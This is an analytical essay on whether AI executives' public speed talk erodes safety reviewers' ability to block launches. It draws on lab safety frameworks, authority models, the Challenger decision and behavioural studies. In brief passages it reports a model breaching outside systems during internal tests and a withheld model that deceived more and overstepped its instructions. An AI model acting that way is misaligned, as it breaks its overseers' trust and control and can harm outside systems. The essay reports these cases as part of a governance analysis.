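# How Leaders' Public Signals Affect Whether Safety Staff Can Block a Launch

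## Who can stop a launch

A launch is the point at which a technology company makes a product or an AI model available to people outside the company. Many companies give a board committee or safety staff a role in that decision. Safety staff, who include security and risk reviewers, are the employees whose job is to find and reduce the harm a product could do. AI companies usually set out the arrangement in a safety framework, a published document that states which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these documents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists their shared elements, including conditions for halting development, testing schedules, oversight arrangements and a procedure for changing the policy.

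Executives who adopt safety frameworks sometimes make public statements about how fast they intend to move that are in tension with those frameworks. Such statements can weaken a safety reviewer's power to block a launch only if the reviewer has that power in the first place. On paper, reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, mostly lack it.

A company can also deploy a model internally, for use by its own employees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate precautions. Only external deployment is a launch, so blocking a launch can leave the model in use inside the company.

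### From finished training to release

Imagine that a lab has just finished training a model. Call it Heron, and suppose that Heron is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a detailed account of what should happen next, so let Heron be an OpenAI model under those rules. (They may not last much longer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal tests.)

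Staff first run a set of automated tests on Heron. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates a dangerous capability. Staff use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI has two thresholds for computer security. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks today, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach "Critical".

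The testers cannot block a launch. They influence the decision through what they measure and write down, so it matters a good deal who they are and whom they work for. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI replied that the team remains.

The testers then submit their results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The SAG may conclude that Heron has or has not crossed a threshold, or it may ask for a deeper study, such as a round of attacks by human experts. If Heron has crossed a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. OpenAI's *Towards safety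 cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This would add a checkpoint well before launch.

After receiving both reports, the SAG makes a recommendation. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The framework also commits the SAG to keeping its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

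The SAG cannot stop the launch by finding Heron's safeguards insufficient. It sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, who makes the go/no-go decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI described the arrangement the same way when it announced the framework. The SAG also cannot delay the decision by withholding its opinion, because Leadership can decide without it. An appendix states that "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any question on which the group needs a final answer.

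The same framework requires a model at the High threshold to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. The rule for Critical models is stricter, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate standards. Although both rules are worded as absolute, the executive they are meant to restrain makes the final judgment on whether the safeguards suffice. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI similarly undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the SAG's recommendations inform the written justification for calling a risk acceptable. A chief executive who ignored that undertaking might have to answer to a regulator, but the SAG would still be unable to stop the release.

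The board may reverse the chief executive's decisions, including approval of a launch, or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports. However, the framework does not require Heron's release to wait for the board's answer, so a board that learns of a problem late would be recalling the product instead of stopping its release.

If Heron had been an Anthropic model, the approval process would have been slightly different. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about the assessment and any plans to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors, learn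 of the decision afterwards. The officer's listed duties include approving deployment decisions, but the procedure has no rule for the only case in which a veto would matter, where the officer says no and the chief executive says yes.

Anthropic does make one exception, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, picks it out. A company can argue that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. When that argument, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Here, then, either body can hold things up by refusing. The approval attaches to the report, though, and Anthropic publishes those every three to six months and not with each model, so a particular launch may fall between two of them. (A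 model significantly more capable than its predecessors gets a published risk analysis of its own.)

Anyone lower down who thinks the company is breaking its own procedure can escalate the concern to someone with more power to act on it. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected violation of its framework. Anthropic describes three channels: an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous line for suspected breaches of its scaling policy. Under that policy, the board gets quarterly updates on such reports and prompt notice when investigators substantiate one that involves a material safety risk. Escalation delays Heron's release only if the person at the top of the channel chooses to act.

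### A veto, and things that resemble one

A veto is the right to block a launch by refusing to approve it. An override is a decision by someone more senior to launch despite a refusal. The SAG has no veto and only gives advice. A chief executive who releases Heron against its recommendation breaks no procedural rule and, strictly speaking, overrides no one, because the SAG had no power to refuse. The distinction matters because much public discussion assumes that any committee with "safety" in its name can stop a launch.

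The power to delay is harder to classify. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC, along with the full board, would have authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed", but this wording leaves unclear who decides when they have been addressed. If the committee decides, it effectively has a veto, because it can remain dissatisfied indefinitely. If management decides, the committee can only postpone the release.

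The people in charge can also decide to wait, as OpenAI did on 28 September 2026 when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had voiced concerns, and that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, thought the version "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the version did badly when OpenAI tested its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Compared with its predecessors, it deceived more readily and more often overstepped its instructions to get a task done. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and gave the company a fair amount of credit for it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes the delay as the company's choice.

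This was probably a good outcome, and it suggests that the concerns of safety staff reached someone who acted on them. But it is almost no evidence that anyone at OpenAI holds a veto. Evidence of a veto would require a case where the person in charge wanted to launch and could not, and the reports describe the company making its own decision. Beaumont also placed the decision within a broader industry push to slow development, so the researchers were pressing for something their leaders already favoured in public. OpenAI's pause of its largest planned reinforcement learning run the previous month is similarly weak evidence, because the company again imposed it on itself, and it applied to training rather than a launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold as reasons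 for that pause.

### The argument

Leaders may publicly favour speed when safety staff want to stop a launch. A public signal is a statement or visible act by a leader from which staff infer what the leader will reward or punish. The most direct kind is undercutting, in which a leader publicly contradicts or belittles a safety rule that is still in force.

1. Leaders' public signals change what staff expect to happen if they block a launch.
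2. Staff who expect a superior to overrule or punish them object less and refuse less.
3. A written rule does not change those expectations if the leader can set it aside.

It follows that public undercutting weakens a written veto, unless the leader lacks the power to set it aside.

In the Heron example, suppose instead that one reviewer has a real veto, so the launch cannot proceed without that reviewer's signature. A week before the decision, the chief executive tells an audience that the company's review process is a relic and that the company will ship on schedule. The rule has not changed, but the reviewer now has to guess whether a refusal would stand and what the consequences would be if it did not. If the chief executive can overrule the reviewer, or replace the reviewer with someone more obliging, the text of the rule is little help, because whether it applies depends on what the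 chief executive wants, which is now public. So the reviewer signs, perhaps with a note about monitoring. The reviewer still has formal authority (the right to decide under the rules), but the chief executive now has real authority over the launch.

On this account, the damage leaves little evidence. No refusal or override is on file, so an auditor who counted overrides would find no problem. A better check is whether the veto is credible, meaning that staff and executives both expect it to hold if its holder uses it.

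Each premise could be false. Staff may already know from meetings whatever a speech would tell them. Some people refuse regardless of what they expect to happen to them, out of conscience or because they have another job waiting. The third premise is the broadest, since a leader can set a rule aside by overriding a refusal, removing the person who refuses, or rewriting the rule. Companies differ in who can rewrite the rule. At OpenAI, a change to the Preparedness Framework goes through the ordinary process, in which the SAG recommends and leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must approve them, in consultation with the Trust. If the argument is right, that difference should matter more to a nervous reviewer than the wording of the veto.

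### Two rival explanations

One objection to the first premise is that staff discount leaders' public talk about speed as advertising, because they know it is meant to please investors, customers and recruits. Staff also have better information. They saw what happened to the last person who held up a release, and they know whether the chief executive reads the reports. If this view is right, safety staff at two companies with the same internal record should behave alike, even if the two chief executives talk differently in public.

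This argument surely has some merit, and it seems most persuasive for general talk about growth and winning, which requires no sacrifice from a leader and singles out no one. It is weaker for undercutting, where the leader belittles a specific rule that certain employees have to apply the following week. A public promise to ship by a given date is also embarrassing to break, and staff know that.

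The other rival view accepts the premises but denies that they explain much. It holds that competition and money decide launches and also lead executives to talk about speed. A company that is short of cash or falling behind a competitor will both boast about speed and disregard its reviewers. An observer would then see both behaviors together at many companies, but a chief executive who stopped boasting would not change how the reviewers were treated.

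The companies' own documents lend this some support. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections, but only if OpenAI judges that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer. This is narrower than Fortune's (2025) report that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic dropped its commitment to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever others did, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace".

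Competition can lower the written standard before any reviewer sees a model, but that doesn't mean it decides every launch. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in a crowded market, which is hard to explain by competition alone, although the pressure could reasonably be said to ease when the whole industry is talking about slowing down. The effects of competition and leaders' public signals are easier to separate when the market stays the same and only the talk changes. If a leader belittles the review process in a quiet quarter and staff then stop objecting, competition is a poor explanation. The argument about public signals would be seriously weakened if objections stopped whenever a rival released something, regardless of what the leader had been saying.

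## Why a written veto can go unused

A reviewer with a written right to block a launch may still approve one that looks unsafe, even when competition has not already determined the outcome. Two economic models of authority inside organisations help to explain why, although neither is about safety staff and one partly supports the opposite conclusion.

### Formal and real authority

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). One of its examples is the ordinary company, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

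The model has a boss and a subordinate, who can carry out one project or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, but each can make an effort to investigate. The boss learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the subordinate does the same with probability e. The two want somewhat different things. If the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead, the boss can expect only a fraction α of her best possible profit, B. If the boss's favourite goes ahead, the subordinate can expect a fraction β of his best private benefit, b. Some projects are bad enough that neither would want to pick one without knowing more about it.

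Now give the boss the formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and ignores him. If she is uninformed and he is not, she accepts his proposal, because anything she picked herself would probably be worse. He then has real authority and no formal authority at all. Before the cost of effort, his expected payoff is

E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b

Oversight can backfire because a subordinate benefits fully from his own findings only when his leader is uninformed. The more she investigates, the less reason he has to. Giving him the formal right to decide solves this problem. He works harder because she can no longer overrule him, but she loses control over the choice. This trade-off is the paper's main result.

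This should temper the last section's finding that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. A chief executive with no time to study a Capabilities Report might accept the group's recommendation nearly every time, which would give the group real authority even without a veto.

An uninformed boss's default choice also matters. In the model, she would rather do nothing than choose without information, which protects the subordinate. A safety reviewer gets the same protection only if an executive who cannot follow the evidence delays the launch. If she launches unless someone proves the danger, her ignorance puts the reviewer at a disadvantage.

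Fear of being overruled can also lead a subordinate to withhold information. Suppose he learns something early that would make his boss's own investigation easier. If he tells her, she is more likely to learn enough to impose her preference. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains from telling her only if β is greater than e, meaning that he would get more from her choice than he could expect from having his own way. When their aims are far apart, he keeps quiet. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has no such reason for silence. So a safety team that expects an executive to use an early warning to prepare a rebuttal may withhold the warning, which would weaken the veto well before anyone has to sign.

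Two of the paper's extensions are discouraging for reviewers. In the first, urgency makes the boss check less and rubber-stamp more, which gives the subordinate making the proposal more real authority. The product team usually proposes a launch, so a rush would give that authority to them. In the second, a boss who deals with many subordinates may build a reputation for overruling them only on matters important to her, and a major launch is very likely to be one of those.

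Aghion and Tirole allow a boss to give away a decision right permanently, through a contract, a corporate charter or the law. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that the boss at the top of a firm cannot do this, because no enforceable contract can stop her from reversing a subordinate's decision. In their model, she can only lend the right by promising not to interfere, and she can take it back.

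What keeps the promise alive, in their model, is that the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. The boss promises to approve the subordinate's proposals, including some she dislikes, because a subordinate who trusts her will search harder for good ones. If she breaks the promise, he stops trusting her and his effort falls. She therefore keeps it only as long as

gain from breaking the promise now ≤ value of the future cooperation she would lose

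A leader who has promised to let others decide has no reason to block a proposal unless she realises it will hurt her. Her temptation to break the promise also depends on the size of the decision, so the promise can survive a hundred minor cases and fail in the one where the most money is at stake. If a reviewer's veto has held on small launches, that is limited evidence that it will hold on a large one. On this account, the firm could hand over a decision permanently only by selling or spinning off the unit that makes it.

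The assumption seems too strong if "the top" means the chief executive, who cannot simply take back an approval right that belongs to the board. It is fairly plausible if "the top" means the board itself, or if the reviewer's right exists only because the chief executive agreed to it. The argument's third premise, that a written rule does not reassure staff if the leader can set it aside, is close to Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's starting point.

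### A reviewer's bet

Neither model includes a speech. A small calculation can add one.

Take a reviewer who has a veto and thinks a model isn't ready. If the reviewer refuses and the refusal stands, that is worth V to the reviewer. If someone senior overrides the refusal, the reviewer loses K, which might be a promotion or the goodwill of colleagues. Signing is worth zero. Let q be the probability, in the reviewer's own estimate, that a refusal would stand. Refusing is then worth

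qV − (1 − q)K

and this is above zero only if q is greater than K/(V + K).

Suppose V is 10 and K is 5, both invented numbers. The threshold is then 5/15, or one third. If the reviewer starts with q at 0.6, refusing is worth 6 − 2 = 4, so the reviewer refuses.

Now the chief executive tells a conference audience that the company just needs to "ship it". Suppose that 20% of leaders who would back a refusal make remarks like this, and 80% of leaders who would override one do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

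q = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

That is below one third. Refusing is now worth about −0.9, so the reviewer signs. The rules and the evidence about the model are the same as they were the day before. The chief executive might even be one of the 20% who would have backed the refusal, in which case the company has lost its veto by accident.

The objection that speed talk is only talk is right if both kinds of leader make the remark equally often, because the remark then carries no information and q stays at 0.6. Whether the remark matters depends on how much more common it is among leaders who would override a refusal. With these numbers, it has to be more than three times as common among them as among other leaders before the reviewer gives in. If it is only twice as common, q falls to 0.43 and the reviewer still refuses, so the veto can survive even if the objection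 is only partly right.

A chief executive's record of accepting refusals also helps. A reviewer who has watched the chief executive accept several unwelcome ones might start at 0.9, and the same remark would lower that only to 0.69.

Job protection works differently because it lowers K and leaves q unchanged. If K falls from 5 to 1, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 0.09. The reviewer at 0.27 still expects to lose, but the penalty for losing is now small enough that using the veto is worth the risk, even after the remark.

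The calculation leaves out conscience by giving signing a value of zero. A reviewer might feel that approving a dangerous product is worse than losing an argument about it. If that reviewer's distress at signing would exceed K, refusing is the better choice however small q is. Some people are like this, but a company can't assume that the person holding the veto will be one of them. More seriously, the calculation also assumes that a reviewer who refuses and wins has nothing to fear.

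### An empty file

Suppose a company announces that in three years its reviewer has never refused a launch and nobody has ever overridden the reviewer. This record is consistent with both an effective veto and an ineffective one. The product teams may know that a refusal would stand, so they bring their plans in early, fix what the reviewer dislikes and drop the launches that would fail. Or the reviewer may be stuck at 0.27 and sign everything.

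Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but note that the count would have to be corrected for "self-censorship" by people who know they would lose. They also propose using questionnaires, looking at whom decisions tend to benefit, and finding out who gets courted in the organisation. The last method seems especially apt here, because product managers have reason to court a reviewer only if they fear the reviewer might refuse.

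A few successful refusals wouldn't prove that the veto works. A reviewer who considers the chance of being overruled will refuse mainly when the leader seems likely to agree, so the success rate of past refusals will overstate how often the veto would hold when the leader disagrees.

### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, a contractor told NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger, then reversed its recommendation a couple of hours later. The shuttle disintegrated 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) printed long stretches of testimony about that evening, which provide an unusually full record of people withdrawing a refusal.

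The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments, and hot gas had damaged them on several earlier flights. The worst leak of soot past a seal had come on the coldest launch so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, and Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

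Thiokol had something close to a veto. Contractors had to certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly, and George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall centre, said on the call that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Another Marshall manager had already told Stanley Reinartz, the head of the shuttle projects office, that they should not launch if Thiokol kept objecting. But Thiokol's managers held this power. Its engineers could only advise them, and Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, testified that he accepted management's right to decide.

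Hardy also said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to fly. He doubted that the April remark went out over the line, so the people in Utah may not have heard it. Kilminster asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty. Boisjoly held up photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad. Each stopped when he saw that he was persuading no one. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision. Kilminster returned to the call and recommended a launch, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

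Nobody at NASA had overridden anyone. The only paperwork was a telefax, signed by Kilminster, recommending the launch. The next morning, Reinartz assured the director of the Marshall centre that the matter had ended in agreement. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials testified that they never heard of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said that he would not have launched if he had. He said this in hindsight, but the Commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have gone ahead.

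The same morning, a second contractor's refusal did not come across clearly. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. By his own account, one of them told the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's director of shuttle engineering said afterwards that this hadn't sounded like one of Rockwell's usual no-go calls. The Commission found the recommendation ambiguous and found that the ice did not cause the accident.

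Boisjoly recalled Hardy, a NASA manager, saying that he would not go against the contractor, so people in Utah had heard that a refusal would stand. This doesn't fit very well with the simple version of the reviewer's bet, in which NASA's reaction should have convinced Thiokol that a refusal would fail. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the engineers still didn't know that people at the other two sites expected the launch to be stopped. Perhaps they gave more weight to Hardy's tone than to his assurance, but it is hard to believe that q alone explains the reversal.

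The value of winning, V, may explain more. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Stopping the launch would still have angered that customer, so V was small, or even negative. If V is negative, no value of q is high enough to make refusing worthwhile. Safety staff could likewise leave a veto unused, even when the company guarantees that every refusal will stand, if they expect to be punished afterwards for refusing.

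Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol couldn't prove this, because one launch at 75°F had also leaked soot and Boisjoly admitted that he could not put a number on his concern. With the burden of proof reversed, uncertainty counted in favour of launching. Lund also said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. He seems to have taken Hardy's dismay as evidence about the O-rings, rather than being afraid of Hardy.

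Mason told investigators that the remarks made little difference to him and had probably affected the engineers more than the managers. His account warrants some caution because he had run the meeting that reversed the recommendation. It also fits poorly with what happened, since the managers gave in while the two most vocal engineers kept their position.

A customer made these remarks to a supplier on a closed call. They are relevant to why people withdraw a refusal, but much less relevant to how a chief executive's public speech affects employees.

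Vaughan concluded that the cause of the Challenger disaster was "conformity, not deviance", which challenges the idea of a reviewer weighing costs and benefits. She had first suspected that NASA's managers knowingly took a chance and broke rules to stay on schedule. "Based on the commission's report, it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers," she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But as Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster*, she closely studied the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules.

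Vaughan's explanation goes back years before the conference call. Engineers saw a little O-ring damage, found reasons why the boosters could tolerate it, and recommended flying. Then they saw a little more. Each step seemed sensible at the time, and she calls this the normalisation of deviance. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she still treats pressure over cost and schedule as important, but says it works by shaping what seems reasonable before anyone starts to calculate. By her account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting further damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe, so most of them were not suppressing a belief that the crew would die.

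She also thinks the case for delay looked weak that night for ordinary reasons. Thiokol's engineers had rushed their charts, and NASA managers found errors in them. Two of the Commission's investigators later compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear relationship. Thiokol had the data, but nobody thought to make the comparison.

Some of Vaughan's evidence counts directly against the idea that Thiokol had already lost its power to refuse a launch. The same booster engineers had earlier caused a two-month launch delay, and NASA had postponed Challenger three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times. If fear of being overruled silenced Thiokol in January, it is unclear why it hadn't done so before. Vaughan also points out that fifteen working engineers took part in the call, but the Commission had only the seven who opposed the launch testify.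 That choice of witnesses partly explains the familiar picture of engineers on one side and managers on the other.

Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since he and Thompson plainly saw a danger and said so until nobody would listen. Vaughan grants that NASA's unusually harsh challenges intimidated both the engineers and the managers at Thiokol, so the "mistake" and "misconduct" readings are closer than they sound.

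The Commission and Vaughan differ more on what would have helped. If the Commission is right about Thiokol's managers, protecting the contractor from its customer's displeasure would have helped. If Vaughan is right, years of emphasis on the schedule had changed what people regarded as an acceptable risk, and protection would have done little for people who no longer saw a reason to refuse. On either reading, NASA's written rules were a weak safeguard. Mulloy had placed a launch constraint on the boosters because of the O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row without the most senior shuttle officials knowing.

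Vaughan's account is probably the better one for most of the engineers on the call. It is less convincing for the four managers who made the final decision, because they had just spent half an hour listening to their own specialists object.

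## Whether leaders' public words change what employees do

The Challenger call was a private one between two organisations, so it is a poor test of the argument's first premise, that leaders' public signals change what staff expect to happen if they block a launch. Researchers have tested something closer to that premise in Brazil during the pandemic, in laboratory firms, at a metalworking plant and on hospital wards. Nobody in those studies had to decide whether to release a product, so their value as evidence for the premise depends heavily on how well each result transfers to launch decisions.

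### What counts as a public signal

A leader's remark or act is a signal if staff infer rewards or punishments from it. The signal is public if staff in general can see or hear it, which includes remarks at a company-wide meeting with no outsiders present but excludes a private message to one reviewer.

An order differs from a public signal because it creates a duty. If a chief executive tells a reviewer to approve a model by Friday, a reviewer who refuses is disobeying, and if the reviewer holds a veto, the order itself breaks the company's rules. A chief executive who tells a journalist that the model will be out on Friday has ordered nothing, and can truthfully say so afterwards. A pay incentive also differs from a signal. A reviewer who delays a launch loses a bonus for shipping on time whether or not anyone mentions the bonus, whereas a signal works only by changing what the reviewer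 believes.

Unlike a chief executive's remark, a culture takes years to build. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) defines culture as the norms and values that people throughout an organisation share and hold strongly. Psychologists who study workplace accidents use a narrower idea, climate, which *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes as employees' shared perceptions of the behaviour that the organisation is likely to support or reward. Staff form these perceptions from all the evidence they have, including leaders' signals.

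The most familiar signals are statements of priority, such as "safety comes first" or "we need to move faster". Undercutting is an especially pointed example. These statements mostly affect q, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a refusal would stand. Announcing a launch date can also lower q, even if the leader's opinion of the reviewers hasn't changed, because the leader would then have to admit to a delay to accept a refusal.

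A leader's public reaction to dissent affects what a reviewer expects to suffer for refusing to approve a launch. An engineer who finds a serious flaw may get thanks or a sarcastic remark in front of the whole company. Staff also draw conclusions from promotions and dismissals, which they can't easily write off as talk. But they can misread these decisions, since companies seldom explain why someone left.

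It is less clear whether some remarks are signals, because that depends on what staff conclude from them, whatever the speaker intended. Suppose a chief executive jokes at a staff party that the safety review is where good products go to die. Staff will probably laugh and forget it if the chief executive delayed a release last month on a reviewer's advice. But if two reviewers have just left, the joke will sound like an explanation of why they left.

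A sales pitch is usually a very weak signal. Staff learn almost nothing when their chief executive tells customers that "nobody ships faster than we do", because every vendor says this. They learn more from a pitch that promises a named customer delivery in March, because it contains a launch date.

Remarks to investors can be signals to staff, even though staff are not the intended audience. Guiso and colleagues point out that employees of a listed company can observe what the chief executive tells shareholders, and that this may damage top managers' credibility inside the firm. Staff might take such a remark more seriously than an internal speech, since investors will ask about it the next quarter.

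If a remark counts as a signal only when staff draw conclusions from it, the claim that signals change what staff expect is true by definition and can't be tested. Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying remarks according to what a well-informed outsider would take them to mean, before looking at how anyone reacted. A study of Brazil's president did this fairly carefully.

### A president against his own health minister

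In March 2020, as Brazil's state governments were introducing distancing rules against COVID-19, President Jair Bolsonaro encouraged people to go out, contradicting the governors and his own health minister. In *More than Words*, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2021) used mobile phone locations to find out whether people acted on what he said. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to undercutting as the argument describes it, because the rules stayed in force and nobody was paid for leaving home.

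To pick out the important dates, the researchers measured how much front-page space four leading newspapers gave to Bolsonaro playing down the disease or opposing distancing. They also scored tweets by him and his three sons as for, against or neutral on isolation, weighting the scores by likes. Two events stood out. On 15 March he joined a street demonstration, taking selfies and bumping fists with supporters. On the evening of 24 March he attacked the states' restrictions in an official address that every television and radio station had to carry.

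A technology company supplied location data from about 60 million phones, covering 3,975 of Brazil's 5,571 municipalities between 1 February and 14 April. The researchers measured the share of phones that stayed within 450 metres of home each day. Within each state, they compared municipalities where Bolsonaro's vote share in the first round of the 2018 election was above the state's median with those where it was below. Comparing within states matters because the states set most of the restrictions, and a state full of his opponents might have tightened its rules in response to him.

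Pro-Bolsonaro municipalities and the others showed no clear divide before the first event. Afterwards, the share of phones staying at home fell by about 1.1 percentage points in the pro-Bolsonaro municipalities relative to the others, and the effect of his interventions lasted at least a week. In-person card spending rose at the same time, but online spending did not. His other official addresses in the period, in which he did not attack distancing, were not followed by similar changes. The working paper also reported a rise in recorded infections about six days later, but that result is shaky because 95% of the daily municipal records showed no cases. The abstract of the journal version, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023), omits it.

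A change of 1.1 points is small when about 53% of phones were staying at home by early April. But every place in the comparison had a mix of supporters, opponents and people who paid no attention, and Bolsonaro's vote share differed by only about 14 points between the two groups. The researchers estimate that each extra point of vote share went with a drop of roughly 0.08 points in staying home. If that relationship held across the full range, which is a big assumption, the gap between a town with no Bolsonaro voters and a town with only Bolsonaro voters would be about 8 points.

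The design measures only the difference between supporters and opponents, so it also cannot show whether supporters went out more or opponents were alarmed and stayed in more. In a company, a reviewer who already distrusts the chief executive might respond to a dismissive speech by resisting more firmly. The effect appeared mainly in municipalities with local television stations or active Twitter accounts, which suggests that the words had to reach people first, though a safety reviewer is unlikely to miss a speech by the chief executive.

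The harder problem is that Bolsonaro couldn't promote or fire his listeners. His speeches probably worked by changing how dangerous people thought the virus was, or by giving them permission to do what they already wanted to do. A reviewer who has spent three weeks testing a model knows more about its dangers than the chief executive does, and should be harder to persuade about them, though Lund's self-doubt on the Challenger call suggests that experts can be swayed too. On the other hand, the reviewer could lose a career by resisting the leader, a risk most Brazilians didn't face. The study therefore shows that a leader can weaken compliance with a rule by talking, but not how much fear of the leader would add to the effect.

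### Leaders in the laboratory

In real companies, dishonest leaders may attract dishonest staff, so it is hard to know who is influencing whom. *Do leaders affect ethical conduct?* (d'Adda, Darai and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by setting up small firms in a laboratory and choosing their leaders at random. The firms competed, and unethical behaviour raised a firm's own earnings but harmed all the firms, which is roughly how people worried about AI competition describe the incentive to cut corners on safety.

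The researchers varied two ways leaders could influence their followers, through prominent statements to the group and through control over how money was shared. Leaders affected their followers' ethical conduct through both. Testing the two separately is useful because they nearly always occur together at a company, where the chief executive who praises speed also approves the bonuses. The experiment also bears on the rival explanation that competition drives both the talk and the conduct. All the firms in it faced competition, so competition alone can't explain the difference that leaders made.

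The experiment does less to capture the pressures that make a reviewer's position uncomfortable. Participants had no professional standard to uphold and would not have to work under the same leader next year. They also gained from cheating, whereas a reviewer may gain nothing from an unsafe launch except avoiding conflict. The experiment's numbers are not reliable estimates for an AI company, but its results make it hard to argue that leaders' statements never affect what people do.

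Leaders also respond to what they think their followers are doing. Grosch, Mueller and Rau (2025) studied dishonesty among team leaders, and a follow-up study indicated that women leaders acted dishonestly when they expected most of their team to do the same. The researchers found no significant difference between women and men when they assigned the role at random rather than letting people choose it, so it may matter who wants to lead. A chief executive who publicly favors speed could likewise be expressing what most of the staff already want. Companies whose leaders favor speed would then also have weak safety reviews, even if the leaders' words had no effect.

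### Changing how supervisors talk

Many psychologists who study safety at work would doubt that speeches matter much. Almost every company says safety comes first, so Zohar and Polachek distinguish the priorities managers state from those they act on. On this view, workers learn the real order of priorities from ordinary days when safety and output conflict. In conference slides about the research, Zohar (2014) gave "This job must be completed on time" as an example of a message about speed and "Take a break if you're tired" as one about safety. He also listed what a supervisor leaves unsaid as part of the message.

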